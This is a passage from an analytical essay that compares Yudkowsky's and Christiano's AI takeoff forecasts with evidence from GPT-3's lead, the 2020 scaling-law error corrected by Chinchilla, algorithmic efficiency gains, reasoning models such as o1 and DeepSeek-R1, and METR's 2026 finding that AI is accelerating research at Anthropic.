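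Yudkowsky and Christiano can therefore both accept OpenAI's graph. Yudkowsky remarked in 2021 that a lot of abilities had seemed to "simultaneously click" between GPT-2 and GPT-3. He told Ngo that systems often contain thresholds as well as smooth curves, and that people imagine one smooth curve only because they don't know the details. Ngo answered that people would reduce the effect of such thresholds by doing whatever the AI still couldn't. Christiano, who looks at usefulness, told Yudkowsky that models improve fairly smoothly with each doubling in size, and that the important question is whether somebody builds the first version before or after it would be a very big deal. He thought Codex's first demonstration was nearly useless.

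GPT-3's early sales support Christiano. But the curve was much less useful as a warning, because although OpenAI could use it to predict a larger model's error, nobody could use it to predict which abilities would come with that error. As late as December 2020, Branwen had found almost no researcher willing to say publicly what models ten or a hundred times larger could do. A regulator watching for a particular dangerous ability would also have struggled to predict it from the curve.

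### How long the lead lasted

Branwen doubted that GPT-3 would start an arms race because he thought OpenAI's competitors were too set in their opinions to try to overtake it until it was too late. He also quoted a remark by the mathematician Norbert Wiener that turned out to be a better guide than Branwen's own prediction. Wiener wrote that the one real secret of the atomic bomb was that it could be built, and that once scientists knew this, others would build one within a few years.

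DeepMind trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion adjustable numbers, in November and December 2020. That put DeepMind only about seven months behind GPT-3, and training began within weeks of Branwen's October search for a rival. On a test of exam questions in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60% and GPT-3 44%. DeepMind kept Gopher secret until December 2021, so the public saw a gap of eighteen months. Before then, in August 2021, the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs released a model slightly larger than GPT-3, and in October Microsoft and Nvidia announced one three times the size of GPT-3. Google's PaLM and Meta's free copy of GPT-3's design followed in spring 2022. Branwen's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) reported that researchers who had once called the idea absurd were by then dismissing it as obvious.

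The neglect therefore ended quickly once there was something to copy, as it did after AlexNet. The lead was also worth little while it lasted, because OpenAI had few customers. Its great commercial success, ChatGPT, came in November 2022, when at least five other organisations had models as large as GPT-3 and several of them could have released a chatbot first. Branwen had predicted that the biggest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. He later called this prediction his most important mistake. After ChatGPT, these companies hurried to give the public access, and Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind.

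Spending on GPT-3 fits Yudkowsky's forecast surprisingly well. In his scenario, one group spends $1 billion before anyone else has spent $100 million. OpenAI spent about $5 million on GPT-3 when the next most expensive language model had cost about $500,000, which is the same ten-to-one ratio at one two-hundredth of the scale. Christiano can reply that the sums were tiny and the immediate returns small, so competitors had no reason to crowd in yet. But a seven-month lead can be a large one. In Christiano's own sketch, AI output doubles within six months once AI takes over the research, so a laboratory seven months ahead at that point would have more than twice its nearest rival's output.

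## The scaling-law error of 2020 and the sources of efficiency gains

By early 2022, GPT-3 and four of its rivals each had more than 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. All five models were too big for the amount of text used to train them. With the same computing budget, each team could have built a better model by training a smaller network on more text. OpenAI's scaling laws of January 2020 had misled them, and DeepMind published a correction in March 2022. For those two years, the well-funded competitors in Christiano's argument were not searching independently, because they relied on the same mistaken result.

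### How to divide a computing budget

Language models read text as tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a long one. For every token, a network does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much work again. That makes six operations in all, so

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3 × 10^23 operations. For the same money, OpenAI could have halved the network and doubled the text.

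In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) looked for the split of compute between network size and training text that gives the lowest prediction error. They trained networks of up to 1.5 billion parameters at OpenAI and found that bigger networks learn more from each token, so it seemed best to use most of any extra compute for a bigger network and to stop training it long before it stopped improving. In their formula, the best network size grows as C^0.73, where C is compute, and the amount of text grows as only C^0.27.

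Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind studied the same problem in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, using more than 400 networks of up to 16 billion parameters. Their three analyses gave exponents between 0.46 and 0.50 for how optimal model size scales with compute, so model size and the amount of training text should grow at about the same rate.

| Increase in compute | OpenAI's rule: size | OpenAI's rule: text | DeepMind's rule: size | DeepMind's rule: text |
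|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 1,000 times | 155 times | 6.5 times | 32 times | 32 times |

If two teams started from the same network and each had a thousand times more compute, the team using OpenAI's rule would build a network five times as large as the other team's and train it on a fifth as much text.

DeepMind tested its rule by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher.

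| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| Training compute | 5.8 × 10^23 | about the same |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| 62 varied language tasks (BIG-bench) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| Harder reading comprehension (RACE-h) | 71.6% | 82.3% |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 exam subjects and worse in four. Its overall score was higher than the 63.4% that a panel of forecasters had predicted for the best model of June 2023. Because it is a quarter of Gopher's size, it costs much less to run. DeepMind also changed the method for adjusting the parameters and the way it cut text into tokens, which may explain some of the difference in performance. Hoffmann and colleagues had only these two large models to compare.

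### Why the two answers differed

Engineers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to a network as training goes on. Hoffmann and colleagues thought OpenAI had gone wrong by timing this decrease for very long runs, even when it was judging a network on a short one.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested that explanation by copying OpenAI's method closely and then correcting it one step at a time. On one of their two collections of text, the exponent for network size changed as follows:

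| Change to the method | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Close copy of OpenAI's experiments | 0.84 |
| Count the work done by the network's last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small networks | 0.60 |
| Match the decay to the length of each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the other settings for each size, with no decay | 0.50 |

OpenAI's own experiments had given 0.88. Its researchers knew that some of their settings were wrong for small networks, so they corrected for this and published 0.73.

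The last layer turns the network's internal numbers into a score for every possible next token. OpenAI left it out when counting parameters and compute, which made little difference for large networks but missed up to 90% of the compute in the smallest ones. Suppose the best use of 100 times more compute is to grow a network from 10 million parameters to 100 million and train it on ten times more text. Leaving out the last layer might change those counts to 1 million and 90 million. The network then appears to grow ninetyfold for 900 times the compute, which gives an exponent of 0.66 instead of 0.5.

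The warm-up is the start of training, when engineers gradually increase the adjustments to the network to full size. OpenAI used the same warm-up of about 1.6 billion tokens for every network. Small networks needed extra text to complete it, so the amount of text a network needs seemed to grow very slowly with size.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by algebra. They took DeepMind's formula, counted parameters as OpenAI had, looked only at small networks, and got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They then trained five networks with at most five million parameters each. The exponent was 0.74 when they counted parameters OpenAI's way and 0.49 when they counted all of them. Both papers found that the decay made little difference, so DeepMind's answer was right but its explanation of why OpenAI's differed was wrong.

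### What the mistake cost

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of text it was trained on. We can use it to estimate how little compute the team would have needed to reach the same error if they had divided it well between model size and training text. Pearce and Song print two sets of constants for the formula, DeepMind's own and a later correction, which give the ranges in the last column.

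| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute used, as a multiple of what was necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA (Google) | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.9 to 2.7 |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.6 to 2.4 |
| Jurassic-1 (AI21 Labs) | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 2.0 to 3.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | 530 billion | 270 billion | 3.0 to 4.9 |

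These figures are rough, because the teams used different text and the formula describes DeepMind's. But they are close to the twofold to fourfold saving that *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) calculated for the leading models of their time.

If every operation cost as much as it did in the $5 million estimate for GPT-3, the five training runs cost about $34 million in total, of which $18 million to $24 million was unnecessary. The models were also expensive to use. A network of 20 to 40 billion parameters could have matched GPT-3's prediction error with between a ninth and a quarter of the computing for each word it produced.

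These sums are trivial for a company like Google, so the delay is a better measure of the damage. Training budgets for notable models were growing about fourfold a year, so wasting a factor of two or three, as DeepMind did with Gopher, set a laboratory back by six to ten months. By the same measure, the correction put Chinchilla less than a year ahead of the trend, compared with three to six years for AlexNet.

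### Should somebody have noticed sooner?

When Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the rule, they warned that their equations contradicted each other at large scales. The rule called for so little additional text that it would eventually predict a lower error than that much text could support. They estimated that the rule must break down at or before about 9 × 10^23 operations, give or take a factor of ten. Training GPT-3 took more than a third of that many operations, and training Megatron-Turing NLG took almost exactly that many. The researchers speculated that the contradiction might instead mark the best performance such models could ever reach.

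Checking the rule would have been cheap. Porian and colleagues analysed about 900 training runs. Even if every run had used the largest compute budget in their main experiments, the total would have been about 7% of GPT-3's compute, or less than $400,000. Pearce and Song trained five networks using less than a millionth of GPT-3's compute. Neither experiment required new hardware or mathematics. But the 2024 researchers had a big advantage because DeepMind had already shown that there was an error to look for.

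This makes the case a good example of neglect. Five sets of wealthy backers paid for the same mistake, and any one of them could have found it for a small fraction of what it was about to spend. The case also resembles the calculation in which rivals share a belief, since most of the teams copied GPT-3's figure of 300 billion training tokens almost exactly.

The other reading starts from how well the mistake hid itself. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, derived a formula for how much compute a team would waste by following OpenAI's rule exactly:

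| Compute budget (operations) | Compute used, as a multiple of what was necessary |
|---|---|
| 10^19 | 1.0 |
| 10^20 | 1.2 |
| 10^21 | 1.8 |
| 10^22 | 3.4 |
| 10^23 | 7.3 |

The rule was nearly perfect at the scale of OpenAI's small experiments. It wasted more compute at larger scales, but every new model was still the best yet, so nobody saw a failure to explain. Hoffmann and colleagues remark that a laboratory can usually afford to train a model of this size only once, so nobody had a second GPT-3 with a different ratio of parameters to training data for comparison.

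OpenAI also wasted less compute by not strictly following its own formula. For GPT-3's budget, the formula gives a network of roughly 500 billion parameters trained on only about 100 billion tokens, which would have used five to eleven times the necessary compute, depending on the constants. OpenAI chose a network about a third of that size and trained it on three times as much text.

DeepMind, which had made the mistake itself, published a corrected rule 26 months after OpenAI published the original. Because DeepMind didn't keep the new rule secret, others soon adopted it. In February 2023 Meta released its LLaMA models, the largest of which had 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, almost the same as DeepMind's Chinchilla. Many developers have since trained small networks on far more text than they would under DeepMind's rule. This wastes some compute during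 training but saves more later if millions of people use the model.

So the laboratories did neglect something that a competent team could have found earlier and cheaply, as Yudkowsky's theory allows. But the efficiency gain was only a factor of two or three, the neglect lasted about two years, and the finder gave the advantage away. An error of this size fits easily within Christiano's forecast. He would have more reason to worry if laboratories could all miss a hundredfold gain, and the way they copied one another did not depend on the size of the gain.

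The corrected rule may be wrong too. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula, and at today's largest budgets its recommended number of tokens per parameter differs from DeepMind's by a factor of about 100. The gap comes from extending two fitted curves far beyond most of the data, which is how the first mistake happened. The leading companies now have private measurements at much larger scales, so they depend less on a published formula than they did in 2020.

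### Many small improvements or a few large ones?

Carl Shulman argued that progress would be steady because, in past technology, a few ideas have not outweighed all the rest. Researchers can check whether this holds for language models by measuring how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same result.

The standard estimate comes from Ho and colleagues, who fitted a scaling law to results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. In their scaling law, each parameter and each token counts for a fixed percentage more every year. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold improvement a year. The data were noisy, and the true halving time could be anywhere from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Growth in spending on compute contributed even more to performance than better methods did.

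Their estimate can't show whether progress was smooth, because their formula assumes it was. They did try versions in which new methods changed the exponents of the scaling law, and these fitted the data almost as well.

Gundlach and colleagues trained small transformers, removed one modern feature at a time and measured how much extra compute the network then needed. Most features saved less than half the compute. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from switching to the transformer, suggested a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, the standard recurrent network before 2017, but the actual combined improvement was 7.9-fold.

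They then trained networks of different sizes to see whether any of these gains grew with scale. A transformer without the later features improved with compute at almost the same rate as a modern one, while LSTMs improved more slowly. When Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the budgets of 2023, they got a total gain of 3,360 times, or 11.7 doublings:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Doublings |
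|---|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with transformers | 352 | 8.5 |
| Replacing OpenAI's rule with DeepMind's | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 1.4 |

If this is right, two changes produced 88% of the doublings and the transformer alone produced 72%. That contradicts Shulman's generalisation, at least for this part of AI.

These figures are uncertain, though. The largest networks tested had about 29 million parameters, and the compute budgets of 2023 were tens of thousands of times larger than those of the experiments. A 25% change in the measured difference between the two trends would move the total to anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even under the more forgiving of two tests. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a total of 6,930 from the same study, about twice the figure in the study's latest version. The factor of 3.7 assumes that developers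 followed OpenAI's rule exactly, but OpenAI itself did not. LSTMs might also have done better if people had spent as many years tuning them at large scale as they have spent tuning transformers.

Gundlach and colleagues also compare their total with the earlier study's figure of 22,000, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Better training text or many minor tricks might account for it. Even if small improvements explained the whole gap, the two large changes would still make up about 72% of the doublings. The conclusion that a few changes dominate is therefore more reliable than any of the exact numbers. But it depends on counting the transformer as one change, although its designers combined several ideas others had already published, including attention.

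Newer estimates disagree widely, partly because they measure different things. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the yearly improvement at roughly two to six times, based on a 2024 study. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from three to 60 times a year. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates methods that every developer shares from those that only one has. It found that shared methods improved efficiency 7.5-fold, while frontier compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, but that some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same ability.

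That last figure somewhat supports Yudkowsky's argument, because it means companies can keep valuable techniques from their competitors. But it compares the most efficient developers with the least efficient, so it gives little information about how far the leader is ahead of the company in second place.

### Gains that look small at first

A method whose advantage grows with scale is easy to underrate. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the part of the error that training can remove fell with training compute C as C^−0.093 for transformers and as C^−0.067 for LSTMs. The compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer, as a multiple of the transformer's compute, therefore grows as C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. The advantage was about eightfold at 10^15 operations. By extrapolation, it was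 about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and several hundredfold at 2023 levels.

A method can even look worse than its rival in a small test and be far better at a larger scale. If a method were half as efficient as the standard one at 10^15 operations, a careful student testing it on one graphics card would reject it. But if its relative efficiency grew at the same rate as the transformer's, it would be about 18 times as efficient as the standard method at 10^19 operations.

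This weakens one of the better arguments for trusting competition in AI, which is that anybody can try a new idea on a small network without asking permission. The result of a small test may be misleading, and only a few companies can afford to repeat it at full size. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that academic laboratories, which have little compute, already tend to develop methods that make good use of small training runs. The number of teams able to recognise the next transformer may be much smaller than the number of people working on AI.

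It also helps explain how progress can depend on a few big ideas and still look smooth. Most of the transformer's advantage arrived in the six years after 2017, as companies raised their budgets, so a graph of performance would show a steady climb even though one invention was responsible for much of it. Christiano's forecast is about that graph, and it can hold even if Shulman is wrong about where the gains came from. The forecast is more likely to fail if a company that already has an enormous budget discovers such a method, because the company could train a model at full scale straight away and get most of the advantage in a single step.

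## Reasoning models: a late discovery, quickly copied

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It did far better on competition mathematics than any model OpenAI had sold before. By then OpenAI was spending billions of dollars a year and had several well-funded rivals, so o1 tests Christiano's forecast in a much more crowded field than Go or the language models of 2020 did.

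The method has two parts. The first is to get a model to write down its intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought. A transformer does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so a model that has to answer immediately must fit all its working into one pass through its layers. Suppose a farmer fills 14 boxes with 6 eggs each, drops 9 eggs and packs the rest into trays of 5, and a model has to find the number of trays. If it writes 84, then 75, then 15, it needs only one easy calculation at a time, because it can read its earlier results.

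The second part is to train the model with reinforcement learning so that its steps lead to right answers more often. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

### From a players' trick to a training method

In the summer of 2020, players of AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on GPT-3, noticed that its characters got more sums right if the player asked them to explain their working. Researchers came to the idea later. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) credits Nye and colleagues with an early version called "scratchpads", which they used mainly to help models work through computer programs.

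In January 2022, Wei, Wang and colleagues showed Google's PaLM model eight problems with the working written out, then gave it new ones (*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*). Its score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, rose from about 18% to 57%, slightly better than a version of GPT-3 that was specially trained for such problems and used a second model to check its answers.

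That May, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) found that a model didn't need the examples. The researchers added "Let's think step by step" after each question and tested a newer version of GPT-3 on GSM8K and an easier set called MultiArith.

| What the model received | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Eight examples with answers only | 33.8% | 15.6% |
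| The question and the added sentence | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Eight examples with working | 93.0% | 48.7% |

Adding "Let's think step by step" raised a model's score on MultiArith from 17.7% to 78.7%, but this somewhat overstates the benefit, because a model that sees only a question may not answer in the expected form. Without the sentence, the model got only 12.8% right on a heads-or-tails puzzle, far worse than guessing, but it got 53.8% when Kojima and colleagues reworded the request for an answer. Examples with answers show the model what form to use, so the 33.8% it scored on MultiArith with such examples is a fairer baseline. The score with the sentence was still 45 points higher. The sentence made little difference on one-step problems, as expected if it works by giving the model room to calculate.

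The training method also dates from 2022. In March of that year Eric Zelikman and colleagues published *STaR* (2022), which works as follows:

1. A model writes out its working and an answer for each problem in a set with known answers.
2. The researchers keep the working that led to right answers.
3. For each problem the model got wrong, they show it the right answer and ask for working that leads there.
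4. They train the model on everything they have kept, then repeat the process.

Nobody has to write any reasoning by hand. OpenAI used a related approach on a large scale for o1 but kept the details secret. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published its recipe.

DeepSeek began with an ordinary language model that could already predict text well. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the first version, R1-Zero, learned from automatic rules that checked whether the final answer was right and whether the working was in the required format. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and the training compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If 4 answers out of 16 are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then scores (1 − 0.25)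 / 0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one scores about −0.6. The training makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely and those in low-scoring answers less likely.

R1-Zero reasoned well, but its written reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek fixed this by first training on a few thousand readable examples, then alternating reinforcement learning with ordinary training on the model's best answers.

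### Checking the competition scores

The most quoted evidence comes from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students. The companies themselves reported the figures below, which cover the 30 questions of the 2024 contest.

| Model | One attempt | Most common of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9% | 13% |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | 45% | 57% |
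| o1, as announced in September 2024 | 74% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 80% | – |

Popular accounts such as *OpenAI o1 & Test-Time Compute* usually say that the score rose from about 13% to 83%. Those figures come from having each model answer every question 64 times and taking its most common answer. With a single attempt, which is closer to how people use a model, the scores are 9% and 74%. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) also ranks o1 among the top 500 students in the United States, but that required a second program to choose from 1,000 answers per question. R1's 80% is a single-attempt score and matches the 79% that DeepSeek reported for the finished o1, since the one-point difference is smaller than the 3.3 points each question is worth.

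The improvement was large by all of these measures, but uneven. ARC Prize, which runs a contest based on unfamiliar visual puzzles, tested o1 and found only modest scores.

### Was the gain there to be taken?

An inadequacy theorist can make a strong case here. Game players found the first trick for free, about eighteen months before Google's researchers published it. The main ingredients of the second trick were public by March 2022, two and a half years before o1.

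The recipe also turned out to be simpler than many people expected. DeepSeek reported trying and abandoning both a model that scored each reasoning step and a tree search like AlphaGo's. It later put the cost of R1's reinforcement learning at $294,000 in chip rental, compared with about $5.6 million for the underlying model. Those sums leave out salaries and earlier experiments, but any large laboratory could have afforded many failed attempts at that price.

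The opposing view is that earlier models were too weak for the recipe to work. This is largely true of the first trick in 2020, since the original GPT-3 got only about 20% on MultiArith with the added sentence. The model that got 79% had been on sale for only a few months when Kojima and colleagues tested it, so most of that gain had only recently become available.

A weak model may learn nothing from this training, because if all 16 answers in a group are wrong, their scores all equal the average and the model gets no guidance. The chance of at least one right answer is 1 − (1 − p)^16, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time will get at least one right answer in 97% of groups. At a 1% success rate this falls to 15%, and at 0.01% to less than 0.2%.

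Experiments on older and smaller models bear this out:

- **GPT-2 (2019)** was too weak. *STaR* reports that it could not get the process started even in arithmetic.
- **GPT-J (2021)**, a free model with six billion parameters, did improve with STaR, but reached only about 11% on GSM8K.
- **Mistral 7B (September 2023)** improved much more when Zeng and colleagues applied a recipe like DeepSeek's to it in 2025. Its GSM8K score rose from about 21% to 75%, though some of that was probably learning the right format. On harder competition problems it went from about 4% to only 16%.

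A model's existing habits mattered as well as its size. In 2025 Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues trained two models of three billion parameters, one from Alibaba and one from Meta, on a number puzzle. Alibaba's model reached about 60%, while Meta's got stuck at about 30%. Before the training, Alibaba's model already tended to check its work and go back when it made a mistake. When the researchers first trained Meta's model on examples of those habits, it caught up, even if the examples ended in wrong answers. So a team whose model failed at first might have been able to fix it, but only if the team had guessed what the model lacked.

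Nobody could have built o1 in 2020, and probably nobody could have in early 2022. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was much stronger than any of the older models in these tests. If it was good enough for the recipe to work, nobody publicly used the gain for about eighteen months. Mistral's results suggest that the recipe would have been useful for school problems by late 2023, but they don't show when it would have worked on the AIME. Eighteen months is therefore closer to a maximum for the delay than a best guess.

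### How quickly rivals caught up

Several groups were looking for this gain before o1 appeared. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) cites further work from 2023 and 2024 on STaR's approach. In February 2024, seven months before o1, DeepSeek published its method of scoring answers in groups, which it had used to train a small mathematics model. People who build theorem-proving programs recognised o1's approach. In a chat thread that van Doorn (2024) opened on the day of OpenAI's announcement, Jason Rute replied within minutes that it strongly resembled what already worked in their field.

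Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Epoch AI's published scores and dates show how long rivals took to overtake three of OpenAI's reasoning models.

| OpenAI model | Released | Score | First rival with a higher score | Delay |
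|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 135.8 | DeepSeek-R1 (139.7) | 4.3 months |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (144.6) | 3.5 months |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.1) | 7 months |

The scores are uncertain by a point or more in either direction, so the delays are approximate. For example, xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of o3 after less than three months, a gap smaller than that uncertainty. DeepSeek had already shown an early version of R1 in November 2024, ten weeks after o1-preview.

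Rivals copied it faster than they had copied GPT-3. *OpenAI o1* points out that OpenAI withheld the training recipe. OpenAI also hid the model's raw reasoning from users. The rivals' success therefore shows that the recipe was not hard to work out once people knew it worked, and that rivals already had good enough models and the right skills. This fits Christiano's expectation that a lead in a crowded field will be short.

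It gives much less information about how long a company could stay ahead in private, because the delays in the table start when OpenAI released a product. In November 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers were excited about an internal project called Q* that could solve school-level mathematics problems. If that was an early form of o1, about fourteen months passed between the first internal success and R1. OpenAI may not have been ahead for all of that time, since its rivals had unpublished work too. But it was further ahead in January 2025 than a comparison of R1 with o1 suggests, because it had announced o3 results a month earlier.

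The releases of GPT-3 and o1 showed rivals that the methods behind them were worth copying. A company that used a new method only for its own research would also avoid giving rivals that evidence. Christiano could answer that secrecy is expensive, since a company that hides its best product gives up customers and may struggle to raise money for the next one. OpenAI did choose to sell o1. But the incentive to sell weakens if a model becomes more valuable for AI research than for serving customers.

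### A jump or a steeper line?

A new method can raise a measure once, after which progress continues at the old rate, or it can speed up all later progress. The two look alike in the first months but have very different effects after a few years.

Epoch AI's newest analysis, which uses data up to September 2026, fits one straight line to the scores of the best reasoning models and another to those of the best non-reasoning models. Non-reasoning models improved by about 6 points a year and reasoning models by about 14. On the day o1-preview came out, the non-reasoning line was at 132.6 and the reasoning line at 137.3, a jump of 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the old rate. AlexNet was about three years ahead of its trend and AlphaGo Zero about ten, so the jump was small by comparison on this broad measure, even though the AIME score had risen eightfold.

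The steeper slope adds nearly 8 points a year over the old trend, so after about seven months it had added more than the initial jump. By June 2026 the reasoning line was about 18 points above where the old line would have been, equal to almost three years of progress at the old rate. Nearly three-quarters of that gap came from the steeper slope.

The change was also hard to see at first. The best reasoning model released that September, o1-mini, scored 136.6. Epoch's 90% range for the next model on the old trend went up to about 137.7, so o1-mini alone did not prove that anything had changed. The finished o1 scored 142.7 in December, well above that range.

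An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found a similar change, from about 8 points a year to 15, but dated it to April 2024, five months before o1. This date may come from fitting a continuous curve, which can't jump and so has to steepen early to reach the later points. The two lines in the newest analysis cross in early 2024, roughly where a continuous curve would have to bend.

There may not have been a sharp break. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve on four measures. On three measures, a one-off jump followed by progress two to three times as fast gave the best predictions overall, but several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well. The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The three measures that showed acceleration consist mostly of mathematics and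 programming tasks, where a computer can check the answers. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, so progress elsewhere may have sped up less.

One of those three measures comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of mainly software tasks, then estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that this length doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, every 131 days when measured from 2023, and every 89 days when measured from 2024. These rates equal yearly growth of about 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold.

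The trend clearly steepened, but METR's figures for the slope depend a good deal on the tasks it chose. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on its older set of tasks. METR measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. It found and corrected a statistical mistake a few weeks after publishing these figures. By May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

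METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that exponential growth continued on tasks with checkable answers, but models remained weaker on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicted that the faster pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. A company that uses 1% of its compute for such training can increase that tenfold in a year without a bigger budget, then nearly tenfold again, but after that it has to buy more chips. By autumn 2026 there was little sign of the slowdown. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that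 OpenAI's newest model at the time scored 166 on Epoch's index. Epoch's trend line, fitted to models released up to June, also gives about 166 for September.

A steeper slope is worth more to a company that keeps its method secret than a one-time jump of the same initial size, because the lead keeps growing. Suppose one company had moved to the reasoning line and kept the method secret for fourteen months while everyone else stayed on the old line. Its lead would have grown from 4.7 points to nearly 14, which is more than two years of progress at its rivals' pace. In fact, the other companies moved to the steeper line within months, so each company gained a great deal but none got far ahead.

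### Anthropic in 2026

Progress may have sped up a second time, at least at Anthropic. From August to October 2026, METR's staff examined the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, a period that already includes the arrival of reasoning models.

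Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the speed-up in Anthropic's model improvement at 1.9-fold, with METR's 95% confidence interval running from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in computing did not explain the change. METR guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

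As a rough check, Anthropic's models gained about 13 points a year on Epoch's public scores from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. From Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, they gained 22 points a year, or 1.7 times as much. If the second period ends instead with Claude Opus 5 in July, the ratio is 1.4.

Part of this may be Anthropic catching up. In October 2025 its best public model was about three points behind OpenAI's, and by June 2026 Anthropic was in the lead. Over roughly the same periods, the yearly gain in the best score from any company rose from 15 points to 18, an acceleration of only 1.2 times. METR's own estimate of the acceleration also fell, to 1.4 times, when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks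 than other companies do.

Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the 2021 debate and now works at METR, thinks the finding is more serious than it sounds. In Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, she estimates how much more research work the doubling would require. Progress comes from bigger training runs and better methods. If each used to contribute half and only the methods have sped up, methods must now improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, and the computing power has not sped up, tripling the rate of discovery takes about nine times as much work. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, she estimates roughly ten times as much work, though she calls this very uncertain.

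If she is right, Anthropic has a valuable research tool that its rivals can match only with equally good models. It also has reason to hide how well the tool works. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers.

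## Forecasts made in 2021 and how they turned out

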